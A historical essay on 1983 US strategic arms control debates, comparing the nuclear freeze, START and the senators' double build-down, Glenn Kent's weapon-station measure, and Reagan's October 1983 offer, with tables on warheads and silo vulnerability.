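Kissinger's best answer was that Soviet missiles were vulnerable too, or soon would be. Both START and a single-warhead agreement would have required Moscow to rebuild its force. START would have left its silos easier to attack, whereas a single-warhead agreement would have made the force safer. The figures in the table support this comparison, but they also show that Soviet silos were in much less danger in 1983 than they would have been under START. Moscow had little need for the protection of a single-warhead agreement until the United States built enough accurate missiles to threaten its silos.

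In the commission's plan, the MX had a purpose despite its vulnerability. It would make the SS-18 a liability for Moscow, much as the SS-18 had made the Minuteman one for Washington. Stone doubted this would work because he thought the heaviest Soviet missiles were already vulnerable to the Minuteman III and that Moscow would respond to a greater threat by buying more missiles. The federation also called the MX a "non-negotiable bargaining chip," since the commission wanted it deployed whatever Moscow did. Kissinger's plan was stronger on this point because it offered to give up the MX in exchange for the SS-18s.

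If Moscow refused, the commission wanted the United States to be free to match the Soviet Union's large missiles. It also insisted that no treaty count an SS-18 and a small missile as equals just because each was one missile. These conditions protected the United States against a one-sided change, but also allowed the competition in large missiles to continue.

### A freeze on the vulnerable design

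Some critics who accepted that the two forces were equal still argued that a freeze would lock both countries into depending on weapons that invited attack. The commission's reasoning supports that argument. Forsberg's version of the freeze would have kept the MIRVed missiles in their silos and banned the small single-warhead missile as a new type.

The same objection applies to START, because its cuts would have left the remaining warheads concentrated on a few large missiles. Of the new ICBMs in the commission's plan, only the small missile, not the MX, would have removed the disadvantage, and it was at least eight years away.

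However, a freeze would also have held back improvements in accuracy by stopping missile tests. Cavaiola and Dombey estimated that two warheads aimed at each of the 1,047 American silos would have left about 240 intact at 1983 accuracy, but only about 60 at the accuracy they expected in 1996. American silos would therefore have been safer under a freeze than under the commission's plan until the small missile was ready. Stone proposed a narrower halt, a "Ballistic Missile Holiday" that would ban new types of land-based and submarine missiles. It would have stopped the Trident II and its future Soviet equivalent, and so preserved the gap in timing that the commission relied on to protect the bombers and ICBMs.

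The timing of a freeze also determines which design it preserves. If the two countries had halted missile testing before the United States developed MIRVs, they would have locked in single-warhead missiles, the design that Kissinger and the commission were trying to bring back in 1983. By then, a freeze would have needed an exception to allow flight tests of the small missile. Since the commission wanted that missile to be able to destroy hardened Soviet targets, the tests would have improved the accuracy that had made silos vulnerable.

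## Guaranteed annual cuts and the double build-down

The two-for-one build-down let a country keep all its old warheads if it deployed no new ones, and it set no limit on the size of the missiles that carried new warheads. In September 1983 the senators tried to correct both faults with a plan that required cuts every year, whether or not a country modernized, and limited destructive capacity, a combined measure of what a side's missiles and bombers could deliver. Reagan adopted part of the plan in October and sent it to the START talks in Geneva.

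### Kent's two objections

Much of the new plan came from Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general at the research institute RAND. In his memoir, published by RAND in 2008, Kent recalls a Senate hearing at which Nunn asked him and two other generals what they thought of the build-down. The other two spoke favorably of it, and time ran out before Kent had to answer. Nunn called the next day to ask why he had kept quiet.

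Kent told Nunn that the plan had no "forcing function." It did not require either side to reduce its arsenal, and it gave both a reason not to modernize. He also objected that it counted missiles regardless of size, so a country could scrap two old missiles and build one much larger one. By the end of April the senators were counting warheads instead, but this only partly met the objection, because a country could still replace small warheads with bigger ones. Nunn accepted both criticisms and asked for a new version, provided it kept the name. Kent wrote it with his RAND colleagues Randall DeValk and Edward Warner.

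Kent had wanted to limit the size of missiles since the early 1960s, when he attended an arms control seminar for Harvard and MIT. He asked the seminar to imagine that each side could have 800 units of destructive power in fixed silos. A side could put eight units on each of 100 large missiles, or one unit on each of 800 small ones. An enemy with 800 units could aim eight at each large missile but only one at each small missile. Kent expected both sides to choose small missiles because they would provide the same total power and be much safer from attack.

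The Scowcroft Commission later used similar arithmetic, but it wanted to limit warheads of roughly equal yield, and nobody could measure the yield of a Soviet warhead from outside. Kent instead proposed limiting missile volume, which analysts could estimate from a missile's length and width. He conceded that volume did not exactly determine destructive power, but a missile six times as large could probably deliver about six times as much.

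### The senators' seven principles

On 9 September 1983, Cohen, Nunn and Percy sent the plan to Brent Scowcroft. The Reagan Library (1983) has released their letter, which lists seven principles for an agreement:

1. An immediate ceiling on ballistic missile warheads.
2. An immediate ceiling, at existing levels, on the destructive capacity of each side's strategic forces.
3. A guaranteed cut in missile warheads every year.
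4. Rules that favor small single-warhead ICBMs and penalize MIRVed ones, for example by requiring a country to destroy three warheads for each new one on a MIRVed ICBM.
5. A guaranteed annual cut in the destructive capacity of missiles and bombers together.
6. No ban on measures that help weapons survive an attack.
7. An immediate agreement on this framework, with a detailed START treaty to follow.

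The senators called this a "double build-down" because two totals would fall. Each side's missile warheads would drop from between 8,000 and 9,000 to about 5,000, and its destructive capacity would drop by about half. Each year a country would calculate one warhead limit from the replacement ratios and another from the annual percentage, and would have to meet the lower one.

In his press release, Nunn said the plan would have the main virtue of a freeze, a cap on warheads and destructive power, and would also guarantee reductions. He said it would avoid what he considered the freeze's "grave danger," a ban on new weapons even when they would make a first strike less tempting. The comparison is fair up to a point, since the first two principles would have frozen the totals at once while leaving each side free to change the weapons within them.

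The senators also wanted to stop telling the Soviet Union what kinds of missile it could have. They thought limits like those in Reagan's START proposal, which set separate ceilings for different types of ICBM, would make agreement impossible. Under their plan, the Soviet Union could keep its largest missiles, but they would use up more of its allowance. The model for the seventh principle was the short agreement that President Gerald Ford reached with Brezhnev at Vladivostok in 1974, which fixed the outline of SALT II years before the treaty. But even a short agreement would have needed counting rules and, for the ratios, a definition of a new weapon.

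### How Kent measured destructive capacity

Kent's unit was the weapon station. *Key Issues for the Strategic Offensive Force Reduction Portion of the Nuclear and Space Talks*, a later RAND study by Warner, Kent and DeValk (1985), gives the formula for counting stations. A missile with several warheads counts as the larger of two numbers: the most warheads its owner has tested on it, or its throw-weight in kilograms divided by 400. For a missile with one warhead, the divisor is 500. A modern warhead needed no more than 400 to 500 kg of throw-weight, so a missile that could lift more than this per warhead would count as if it carried extra warheads.

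The table applies the formula to five missiles of the time.

| Missile | Throw-weight | Warheads counted | Throw-weight divided by 400 or 500 | Stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet SS-18 | 7,600 kg | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| Soviet SS-19 | 3,600 kg | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| American Minuteman III | 1,000 kg | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| American Minuteman II | 700 kg | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| American Poseidon | 1,500 kg | 14 | 3.75 | 14 |

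An SS-18 carries ten warheads but counts as 19 stations. If the Soviet Union replaced one with ten small missiles, each with one warhead and no more than 500 kg of throw-weight, it would keep ten warheads but use only ten stations. The formula therefore encourages countries to choose small missiles but does not require it.

In Kent's tables, an ordinary bomber counts as one station for every 50,000 pounds of takeoff weight, and a bomber with cruise missiles counts as twice as many. A B-52 with cruise missiles counts as 19.5 stations, about the same as an SS-18. Warner and colleagues thought this was the right way to weigh the American advantage in bombers against the Soviet advantage in heavy missiles.

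Kent's totals for the middle of 1983 show how much the measure narrows the gap between the two forces.

| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Missile throw-weight | 5.3 million kg | 1.8 million kg |
| Missile stations | 13,700 | 8,990 |
| Bomber stations, active aircraft | 2,286 | 4,666 |
| All stations | 15,986 | 13,656 |

The Soviet lead is almost three to one in throw-weight, but about 1.5 to one in missile stations and less than 1.2 to one when bombers are included. The choice of which aircraft to include changes the totals by more than this remaining gap. Kent counted 308 retired B-52s separately, at about 3,000 stations, and adding them would put the United States ahead. The Soviet total includes 1,155 stations for the Backfire, which the SALT treaties left out. The senators could therefore reasonably describe the two sides as roughly equal in destructive capacity, but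 they could not have used this measure to show that either side was behind.

Warner and colleagues gave the limits of the double build-down as 5,000 missile warheads and 8,500 stations. On Kent's figures for active forces, the Soviet Union would have had to give up about 7,500 stations and the United States about 5,200. As with other equal ceilings, the side with the newer missiles had more to lose. The United States could have made most of its reduction by retiring its 304 Poseidon missiles, which counted as 4,256 stations and were due to be retired by the navy anyway. The corresponding Soviet choice was to scrap all 308 SS-18s, which counted as 6,160 stations in Kent's tables and were among the Soviet Union's newest and best missiles.

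The plan still let either country have more bombers by accepting less missile throw-weight, or the reverse. Warner and colleagues estimated that the United States could keep about 275 bombers, 100 of them with cruise missiles, and 1.4 million kg of throw-weight, while the Soviet Union could keep 3.2 to 3.4 million kg of throw-weight but no more than 50 heavy bombers, none with cruise missiles.

The most important omission was accuracy. Kent acknowledged that good engineers could get more explosive power and better aim from a missile of a given size. A country could therefore become better at destroying silos while its number of stations fell. Warner and colleagues described another formula, which adds the number of warheads to the throw-weight divided by 500. It gives 25 for the SS-18 and 17 for the Poseidon instead of 19 and 14, so negotiators could have argued over the formula as well as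 the limits. Many officials in Washington thought such composite measures were too complicated, and Kent knew of no treaty that had used weapon stations.

### Reagan's October offer

Reagan set out the American offer in National Security Decision Directive 106, a secret order of 4 October 1983. The table compares the directive with the senators' letter.

| Subject | Senators' letter | Reagan's directive |
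|---|---|---|
| Missile warheads | down to about 5,000 by an annual percentage | down to 5,000 by about 5 percent a year |
| New MIRVed ICBM warheads | for example, 3 old ones for each | 2 old ones for each, as a basis for discussion |
| New SLBM warheads | no ratio given | 3 old ones for every 2, as a basis for discussion |
| New single-warhead ICBMs | favorable treatment, no ratio given | no ratio given |
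| Destructive capacity | one falling limit on missiles and bombers, down to about half | discussion only, with no target |
| Bombers | part of the limit on destructive capacity | a separate reduction in the number of aircraft |

Some accounts give a 1:1 ratio for single-warhead ICBMs. That ratio would have fit the aim of encouraging small missiles, but neither the letter nor the directive includes it. Reagan asked only for "variable ratios" that would favor more stabilizing weapons, and the two ratios he listed were for MIRVed ICBMs and submarine missiles.

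The annual percentage was the firm part of the offer. Reagan told his negotiators to start discussing the ratios, but not to add a specific one to the American position until officials had worked out definitions and verification rules, which he wanted done before the end of the round. The distinction confused people at first. On the evening of the announcement, The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour, a public television program, introduced the plan as an offer to destroy two old missiles for each new one. Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, explained that only the schedule of reductions was firm.

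In September, officials had recommended only the annual percentage cut. The paper that Clark sent to Reagan listed ratios among several concessions to avoid if possible. If they had to offer a ratio, officials preferred 3:2 for all missile warheads. Reagan chose the alternative of separate ratios for ICBMs and submarine missiles.

Reagan also offered a joint working group on the build-down. Howe told Shultz that the National Security Council staff wanted the group to make the administration seem to be putting the build-down into effect at once, and to keep it away from the main START proposals. Rowny, the chief negotiator, was extremely upset because he feared that Soviet negotiators would use the group to block discussion of everything else. Howe expected the administration to drop the working group, but Reagan announced it in the Rose Garden a few days later.

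The bomber reduction was less demanding than it sounded. Negotiators would count aircraft, not the weapons on them, and would start from the numbers in SALT II, with stored B-52s included. In Kent's tables, the United States had 265 active B-52s and 308 retired ones, 573 altogether. It could have met the proposed limit of 400 by scrapping 173 retired aircraft and keeping every active one. The Soviet Union had fewer than 150 heavy bombers, excluding the Backfire, so it would not have had to scrap any.

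Reagan offered a little more on cruise missiles. The Soviet Union had complained that the American proposal protected some 8,000 of them. Reagan told his negotiators to say that the United States would discuss limits closer to the number it planned to build if Moscow showed flexibility in return. He also told them to propose a ban on cruise missiles with more than one nuclear warhead.

### How quickly warheads would have fallen

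The September paper specifies that the 5 percent applies to the number of warheads when the treaty enters into force. Each side would start at 8,800 accountable warheads and lose 440 a year, reaching 5,000 in about 8.6 years. If the 5 percent applied to whatever remained each year, the annual cuts would shrink and reaching 5,000 would take about 11 years.

| After | 440 warheads a year | 5 percent of the remainder each year |
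|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7,040 | 7,168 |
| 8 years | 5,280 | 5,838 |
| 9 years | 5,000 | 5,546 |
| 11 years | 5,000 | 5,005 |

A build-down ratio sets no timetable and might not bring a side down to 5,000 warheads. A side that replaced all 8,800 of its warheads would end with about 5,870 if it retired three for every two it deployed. If it retired two for every one, it would end with 4,400 unless it stopped at the agreed floor of 5,000. Officials wrote that the annual percentage cut had the same effect as a two-for-one rule but guaranteed that the Soviet Union would reduce. The final numbers would be roughly the same, but each side would have had to deploy 3,800 new warheads to reach 5,000 under a two-for-one rule.

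Reagan's split ratios would also have treated the two countries differently. Kent's tables list 8,513 accountable missile warheads for the United States and 8,514 for the Soviet Union. If each country replaced all of its missiles with new MIRVed ones, keeping land-based warheads on land and sea-based warheads at sea, the United States would end with about 5,320 warheads and the Soviet Union with about 4,630, before the floor applied. The Soviet total would be lower because most Soviet warheads were on ICBMs, which had the harsher ratio. The senators wanted the rules to penalize such missiles, but Moscow could easily have seen this as another attempt to reshape Soviet forces.

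### When the ratios would have mattered

Each year, whichever rule produced the lower warhead total would apply. Under the 2:1 ratio, a country would have had to deploy more than 440 new MIRVed ICBM warheads in a year before the ratio required a larger cut than the percentage rule did. Under the 3:2 ratio, it would have had to deploy more than 880 new submarine warheads.

Those are high numbers. If the United States had deployed its 100 MX missiles evenly over three years, along with one Trident submarine a year, the MX would have added about 333 warheads a year, requiring a net reduction of 333 at 2:1. The submarine would have added 192, requiring a net reduction of 96 at 3:2. The total of 429 is just below the 440 required by the percentage, so the percentage would still have determined the annual cut. If the MX deployment had taken two years, the total would have been 596 and the ratios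 would have determined the cut instead.

The ratios were supposed to steer both countries towards safer weapons, but they would not have done so in a year when the percentage applied. A country that deployed no new warheads that year would have retired 440, and one that deployed n would have retired 440 + n. Each new warhead would have required retiring one more old one, whether the new one was on an MX, a submarine or a small mobile missile. The penalty on MIRVed ICBMs would have applied only during rapid modernization.

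The penalty would have applied much sooner at the 3:1 ratio the senators suggested. Deploying 333 new MX warheads would then have required a net reduction of about 667, well above 440. By choosing 2:1, Reagan made it likely that the United States could deploy the MX without any extra reduction.

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, missed this in the same television discussion. He argued that 100 MX missiles would force the United States to give up 2,000 warheads on safer weapons, so the MX would be the last thing anyone would want to build under a build-down. That is right for a plain two-for-one rule, but under the October offer the United States would have had to retire 1,320 warheads over three years even without the MX. Deploying the MX over those three years would have added 1,000 retirements, not 2,000.

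### Warheads that existed only in the count

The starting figure of 8,800 included warheads that neither side had deployed. The September paper put the actual numbers at about 7,300 American and 7,900 Soviet warheads. The Poseidon accounts for about 1,200 of the 1,500 American warheads that were counted but not deployed, because each of the 304 missiles was counted as carrying about four more warheads than it did. The Soviet Union had a similar but smaller gap. For example, the SS-N-18 submarine missile counted as seven warheads, but Kent's estimates imply that it carried about five on average.

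Officials expected critics to say that they were offering to retire 1,500 warheads that did not exist. They gave Reagan several answers:

- The largest number of warheads a country had tested on a missile was the only number the other side could verify. A lower count might also let the Soviet Union load more warheads onto existing missiles during the reductions.
- The two governments had already used these rules in SALT, so they would be fairly easy to negotiate.
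- The number that mattered was the last one, and the goal was still 5,000 actual warheads.
- Starting from 7,300 and 7,900 would have meant that the Soviet Union either cut faster or took longer to finish.

The last answer is about appearances, but the problem was real. If each side had cut 5 percent of its deployed warheads a year, the United States would have lost 365 a year and reached 5,000 in 6.3 years, while the Soviet Union would have lost 395 a year and taken 7.3 years. Using 8,800 as the starting figure for both sides hid this difference.

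Counting accountable rather than actual warheads also made the early reductions easier for the United States, because its older force contained more of the missiles that earned extra credit. Retiring about 31 Poseidons would have met a year's quota of 440 while removing only about 310 actual warheads. Retiring about 270 would have covered the entire 3,800, though this would still have removed about 2,700 actual warheads. Adelman and Rowny publicly described the plan as a cut of one-third, which is about right for deployed warheads, but it was a 43 percent cut in accountable ones.

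### What the annual percentage did for the lock-in charge

Lehman's objection to the two-for-one rule still worried officials in September. They told Reagan that Moscow might welcome a rule under which only modernization triggered reductions, because its forces were newer and it could delay further modernization for several years.

With an annual percentage cut, neither side could avoid reductions by building nothing. Even if the Soviet Union had built no new weapons, it would still have lost 440 accountable warheads a year until it reached 5,000. Because the percentage applies to the total, it also avoids the hardest question in the original plan, which was what counts as a new weapon. Each side would have to verify the number of missiles of each type, but not whether the missile in a silo was an upgrade.

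In the earlier example, Countries A and B each have 10,000 weapons, of which 8,000 are modern in A and 2,000 in B. Under a two-for-one rule, B could fall to 6,000 weapons while A kept all 10,000. If both must instead cut their totals by 5 percent of the original number each year until they reach 5,000, each loses 500 a year for ten years. B can end with 5,000 modern weapons by building 300 a year, and A can do so without building any. At 300 new weapons a year, the two-for-one ratio never requires B to cut its total by more than 500 a year. The outcome is the same as under an equal ceiling of 5,000 with one-for-one replacement.

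Adding a guaranteed annual percentage cut made the build-down much more like START, with an equal ceiling and a schedule for reaching it. This deals well with a disadvantage in numbers or age, since the side with older weapons can replace them without ending up with a smaller force. A side that modernized very quickly could still fall below the other for a few years, but its reductions would stop at the floor, and the other side would later come down to the same level.

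A guaranteed annual cut would do little to reduce vulnerability. William Van Cleave, Reagan's senior defense adviser in the 1980 campaign, said on the program that reductions might make weapons more vulnerable, depending on the ratio of warheads to missiles. The arithmetic of silo attacks supports him. A uniform cut in warheads leaves that ratio unchanged, and a country that met its quota by retiring small missiles first would raise it. The senators' limit on destructive capacity could have pushed both sides to lower the ratio every year, but in Reagan's offer it was only a subject for discussion.

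### The fifth round in Geneva

The fifth round of START opened in early October and ended on 8 December 1983 without a date for the next one. McFarlane passed Rowny's account of the round to Reagan in *Ambassador Rowny's End-of-Round Report on START*. Rowny had spent most of the round presenting the build-down, and he reported that the Soviet negotiators had "marked time" and added almost nothing. They agreed to a working group on confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information to prevent misunderstandings, but not to one on the build-down.

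Kent's memoir gives a different version, in which the Soviet delegation had orders before the session to walk out and never gave the plan a hearing. Rowny's letter is more reliable here because he was in the room and wrote at the time. Both men nonetheless blamed events outside START. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe, and the two countries were negotiating separately over such weapons. On 23 November, after the West German parliament had voted to allow the Pershings, Soviet negotiators ended that round of the separate talks and set no date to return. The Soviet START delegation referred more and more often to the new missiles. Rowny thought it was keeping open the option of demanding that they count under START.

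Administration officials wrote in September that Moscow was unlikely to make any major move in START until the situation in Europe became clearer. Reagan predicted in his October directive that the deployments would hurt that round of talks. Soviet silence in Geneva is therefore weak evidence about the build-down itself, because the Soviet Union might have ignored almost any American proposal that autumn.

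There is also little evidence that Moscow liked the plan. On the evening of Reagan's announcement, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations called for a freeze on all nuclear weapons systems, though his speech had been arranged before the offer. In *Soviet Policy Toward Strategic Arms Reductions, 1982-1987*, Kartchner (1988) found only one significant change in the Soviet position between the opening of START and the end of 1983. That change, which included permission for 120 bombers with cruise missiles, apparently dated from the summer, before the offer.

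In September, American officials predicted that the Soviet Union would most likely object that the plan left out bomber weapons. They also expected Moscow to object, perhaps without saying so, because it wanted to keep far more than 5,000 missile warheads. After the round, Rowny complained that the Soviet Union was trying to put all nuclear weapons under one total, and wrote that a bomb on an aircraft was in no way equal to an SS-18 warhead.

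The omission mattered because the United States led in bomber weapons. Kent estimated that in 1983 it had about 2,900 and the Soviet Union about 1,200, including those on the Backfire. If both cut their missile warheads to 5,000 and left their bombers alone, the United States would have about 7,900 weapons and the Soviet Union about 6,200. The American lead of 1,700 would be proportionally larger than before, and the planned cruise missiles could have increased it. Moscow could therefore argue with some force that the proposal would lock in an American advantage, though the proposal did not forbid the Soviet Union to build bombers of its own.

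Reagan replied in the directive that slow bombers had to get through extensive Soviet air defenses, which the talks did not limit. Warner and colleagues later counted 10,000 Soviet surface-to-air missiles and 2,500 interceptor aircraft, while the United States had no such missiles and 261 interceptors. Reagan's argument justifies giving a bomber weapon less weight than a missile warhead, but not leaving it out of the count.

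Kent's measure offered a way to settle the dispute because it would have put both sides' advantages under one falling limit. Reagan moved partway towards it by telling his negotiators to look for trades between areas of American and Soviet advantage. Rowny told the Soviet delegation that the United States could relate the capacity of its bombers to that of Soviet missiles, but he had no exchange rate to offer. Two years later, Warner and colleagues concluded that the United States could not expect large reductions in Soviet missiles unless it accepted considerable limits on the growth of its own bomber force.

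## Reductions that allow new weapons: the objection from freeze supporters

American officials worried that a build-down might leave the United States with fewer weapons than the Soviet Union, and they expected Moscow to complain that the October offer left out bomber weapons. Freeze supporters objected that even if the two sides ended up equal, letting each side replace old warheads with new ones would allow both forces to become better at destroying each other's missiles while shrinking every year.

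### How a smaller force can be more dangerous

The objection follows from an assumption behind the freeze. According to *The SDI*, a study of the American anti-nuclear movement, Randall Forsberg assumed in her 1980 proposal that nuclear war would become more likely with both further growth in the number of weapons and the development of counterforce weapons, which can destroy the other side's weapons. A build-down deals directly only with the growth in numbers.

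Christopher Paine thought the capability of weapons mattered more than their number. At the hearings of the Federation of American Scientists in March 1983, he said that 75 to 80 percent of the arms race was now in capability and perhaps only 20 percent in numbers. He called the build-down "an enormous loophole" and saw little virtue in throwing away obsolescent warheads. He thought the build-down might speed up modernization by making new weapons politically acceptable. Alton Frye asked whether he would still object if limits on the quality of weapons could not be achieved in the next two to eight years, and Paine said he would.

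Paine's percentages were an impression, but a simple calculation shows that the effect could be large. Suppose a country has 1,000 old warheads, each with a 30 percent chance of destroying a silo, and its opponent has 500 silos. If it aims two warheads at each silo, the chance of destroying it is 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent, so the attack destroys about 255 silos. The country then replaces every two old warheads with one new one, which leaves it with 500 warheads that have the same explosive power but half the average miss distance. By the usual formula, one new warhead is as effective against a silo as four old ones, so its chance of destroying a silo is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. With one warhead aimed at each silo, the new force destroys about 380 silos, roughly 50 percent more than the old force did with twice as many warheads.

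The improvement in this example is realistic, since Cavaiola and Dombey credited the MX with twice the accuracy of the Minuteman. But the result depends on the old warheads having a low chance of destroying a silo. If each already had an 80 percent chance, the same trade would raise the number of silos destroyed only from 480 to 499. The objection therefore applied more to American modernization than to Soviet modernization, because Soviet ICBMs could already destroy most American silos.

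In their letter to Senators Kennedy and Hatfield, von Hippel and Stone made a similar argument without the arithmetic. They wrote that a rule treating all warheads equally would encourage larger ones. It would permit destabilizing weapons, including missiles able to destroy silos and missiles with very short flight times, such as the Pershing II, along with stabilizing ones. And because each side could choose its own mixture, neither could predict what the other would build.

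The May newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists called the build-down a plan for "progress through procurement" and predicted that weapons planners, if free to choose, would buy the most dangerous weapons. Frye had predicted that planners with fewer weapons would look for ones that could survive an attack. Both predictions could be right, because a missile can be both hard to destroy and good at destroying other missiles.

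Senator Alan Cranston, a California Democrat, raised this objection on the Senate floor on 31 October 1983, saying that Reagan's plan would "institutionalize a qualitative competition" in more accurate missiles (Congressional Record, 1983). He argued that the build-down's supporters assumed new weapons would be more survivable than old ones, but that the MX was not. He also said that significant reductions could take decades. That was a fair criticism of a plain two-for-one rule, but Reagan's October offer would have brought each side down to 5,000 missile warheads in under nine years.

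### What the American program would have added

Cavaiola and Dombey's study for the Congressional Budget Office, published in May 1983, allows a better test because it counts accurate warheads separately. In its main scenario, the Soviet Union launches a major attack on American weapons after a period of warning, when nearly all American forces are ready to retaliate. Cavaiola and Dombey estimated how many American warheads would survive and how many of those could destroy "hard targets" such as missile silos and command bunkers. The table gives their results for Reagan's program without arms control limits. The last row is calculated from the other two.

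| Surviving American warheads | 1983 | 1990 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,000 | 9,900 | 9,300 |
| Able to destroy hard targets | 1,400 | 3,900 | 6,700 |
| Share able to destroy hard targets | 23% | 39% | 72% |

Over the whole period, the number of surviving warheads rises by 55 percent, and the number that can destroy hard targets almost quintuples. If hard-target warheads had stayed at 23 percent of the surviving force, there would have been only about 2,200 of them in 1996. The years after 1990 illustrate the objection most clearly. As older submarines and bombers retire, the surviving force falls by 600 warheads, but the number that can destroy hard targets rises by 2,800.

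The results depend on the scenario. An attack without warning would leave roughly 60 percent as many warheads, or about 4,000 able to destroy hard targets in 1996. Cavaiola and Dombey also assumed that 600 small single-warhead missiles would survive, although the United States had not yet designed the missile or decided how to base it.

The Defense Department described the same program very differently. In April 1983 Lehman sent Senator Jeremiah Denton, an Alabama Republican, a paper that Denton later put in the Congressional Record. The paper said the program was not designed to increase the total number of strategic systems, which would stay within the SALT II limit of 2,250. Even if the number of missiles and bombers did not increase, the number of accurate warheads they carried could multiply.

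Cavaiola and Dombey estimated that START would have cut the number of surviving American warheads by 15 to 20 percent but hardly reduced the number that could destroy hard targets. In 1996, about 7,400 to 7,900 warheads would have survived, of which perhaps 85 to 90 percent could destroy hard targets. The SALT II limits would have reduced the surviving force by 6 percent in 1990 and hardly at all by 1996.

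The October offer came after the study, but it kept the START ceiling of 5,000 missile warheads, so its effect on missiles would probably have been similar. Its limit of 400 bombers would not have constrained the program, because Cavaiola and Dombey expected the United States to have only 328 in 1996.

The senators' original two-for-one rule was stricter because it covered bomber weapons too. If the United States had replaced all its 8,800 warheads, it would have ended with 4,400. If all of these could destroy a hard target and two-thirds survived an attack, about the proportion in the 1996 projection, roughly 2,900 would remain. That is less than half the number in the unrestricted program but twice the number in 1983. Even a strict ratio would have limited the growth in accurate warheads without necessarily preventing it.

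A country could also improve its missiles without replacing them. Cavaiola and Dombey described a cheaper alternative to the MX, which was to put its guidance system on all 550 Minuteman IIIs and more powerful warheads on 250 of them. This would cost about $14 billion and increase the ability to destroy hard targets quickly by at least as much as the MX would. Officials' draft definitions for a build-down did not count new guidance as modernization, so the United States could have put new guidance on the other 300 missiles, with their 900 warheads, without retiring anything.

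### Which new weapons were safer designs

One of Nunn's arguments for the revised build-down was that, unlike a freeze, it would allow changes that made a first strike less tempting. The value of allowing such changes depends on which weapons the two countries would have built.

The table compares the main American programs on the two points that decide whether a weapon is stabilizing.

| New weapon | Likely to survive an attack | Able to destroy silos quickly |
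|---|---|---|
| B-1B and stealth bombers | yes, if they take off in time | no |
| Small ICBM | yes, if mobile | yes, but with only one warhead per missile |
| Trident II | yes, at sea | yes |
| MX in existing silos | no | yes |

The bombers best support Nunn's claim. They are slow, and Cavaiola and Dombey expected the B-1B to escape an attack on its bases more often than the B-52. The small missile also supports the claim, if the United States could afford to hide it, but the MX is the clearest case against the claim.

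The Trident II is harder to classify, and it mattered much more than the MX. Cavaiola and Dombey calculated that in 1996 the MX would provide 7 percent of the surviving warheads that could destroy hard targets quickly if Trident II warheads were excluded, and 1 percent if they were included. Since they expected only about 50 MX warheads to survive, the total number of such warheads must have been about 700 without the Trident II and several thousand with it.

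In the policy paper that Clark sent Reagan in September, administration officials wrote that the Trident II would let submarines use more of the ocean and so make them harder to find. They also wrote that, together with the MX, it would encourage the Soviet Union to give up large missiles in silos. It could do that only by threatening those missiles, which made it more dangerous to the Soviet Union than the submarine missiles it replaced.

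Neither the senators' version of the build-down nor Reagan's would have discouraged the Trident II much, because both penalized land-based MIRVed missiles more than sea-based ones. Both would therefore have treated the Trident II more favorably than the MX, although the Trident II would have contributed far more surviving warheads able to destroy silos.

The Federation of American Scientists warned that the Trident II could repeat the experience of the MIRV, which the United States had introduced first and which later made its own silos vulnerable. Senator George Mitchell, a Democrat from Maine, told the Senate that the United States had deployed submarine missiles in 1960 and the Soviet Union in 1968, and that the United States had MIRVed missiles in 1970 and the Soviet Union by 1975. If Moscow copied the Trident II as quickly, American silos would face accurate missiles from nearby waters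 by the mid-1990s. A freeze in 1983 would have stopped both countries' versions, which a build-down would have allowed.

But many supporters of the freeze also wanted some new weapons. Senator Jake Garn, a Utah Republican, pointed out in the same debate that some colleagues who backed it favored the B-1, the stealth bomber, the Trident submarine or the small ICBM. To Garn this showed that they knew weapons had to be judged one at a time, and that a freeze was a "meat ax approach" to arms control. Paine had made a similar concession in March, when he told William Hyland that he would let a single-warhead ICBM replace a MIRVed one if both countries agreed.

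The two camps therefore differed less over whether any new weapon could be useful than over how to decide which ones to allow. Paine wanted the two governments to stop everything first and then negotiate over the programs each insisted on continuing. Under a build-down, each government could build what it liked, provided it retired old warheads in exchange. Paine's method let each side veto the other's most threatening plans, but it also let Moscow veto weapons that would have made American forces less vulnerable. The build-down avoided that problem by giving up control over the quality of new weapons.

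Von Hippel and Stone thought Congress could support both approaches, and they told Kennedy and Hatfield that the Senate could ask Reagan to propose both to Moscow. William Arkin went further, saying that a build-down would bring no benefit unless a comprehensive freeze on new weapons systems accompanied it. That overstates the case, since retiring large missiles in silos would have reduced the threat to the other side even if modernization continued elsewhere. His combination would still have closed the loophole that Paine described, but it would also have revived the complaint about aging American forces.

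### The build-down and the votes for the MX

Freeze supporters also suspected that the build-down was a way to sell new weapons to Congress. The Federation of American Scientists called arms control the "gift wrapping" in which the administration presented these weapons. There is good evidence that the build-down served this purpose, especially for the MX.

In December 1982, the House voted 245 to 176 against paying for MX production. In *Leaning on Scowcroft*, Miller (1983) argued that Reagan then created the Scowcroft Commission to find a plan that a majority could accept. Its report offered something to supporters of the MX, the small missile and arms control. But opponents of the MX would have to accept it at once, in exchange for a small missile ten years later and a treaty that the United States could not guarantee.

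The build-down's sponsors had earlier opposed putting the MX missile in existing silos. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Cohen and Nunn endorsed a March 1982 subcommittee report that found too few missiles would survive an attack to justify the cost of $2.6 billion over five years. The report also warned that such vulnerable targets might make a crisis more dangerous. In their April 1983 letter to Reagan, the two senators nevertheless supported the Scowcroft Commission's program, including the MX.

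In their September letter to Scowcroft, released by the Reagan Library, they made the connection again, calling the coming START round and the autumn votes on the MX "closely related matters" and urging Congress and the administration to agree on both. By then 43 senators had cosponsored the build-down, so Reagan had a strong reason to listen.

Reagan's officials were franker in private. In the paper Clark sent him for a meeting on 10 September, they wrote that they saw no need for fundamental changes in the START position but thought the administration had to offer some form of build-down "to assure support for defense programs" in the coming budget votes. They wrote that Congress wanted a build-down and changes in START in return for supporting the weapons program. In his covering memorandum, Clark told Reagan that the main decision was whether the proposal went far enough to protect that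 program and head off less welcome ideas from Congress.

This is strong evidence about why the administration offered a build-down that autumn. But whatever Reagan's reasons, the annual cut would have required each side to retire 3,800 accountable missile warheads, so the offer was not necessarily empty. Senators who might otherwise have had little influence over START also gained from the bargain, using their votes on the MX to get a proposal that Reagan's officials would not have made on their own.

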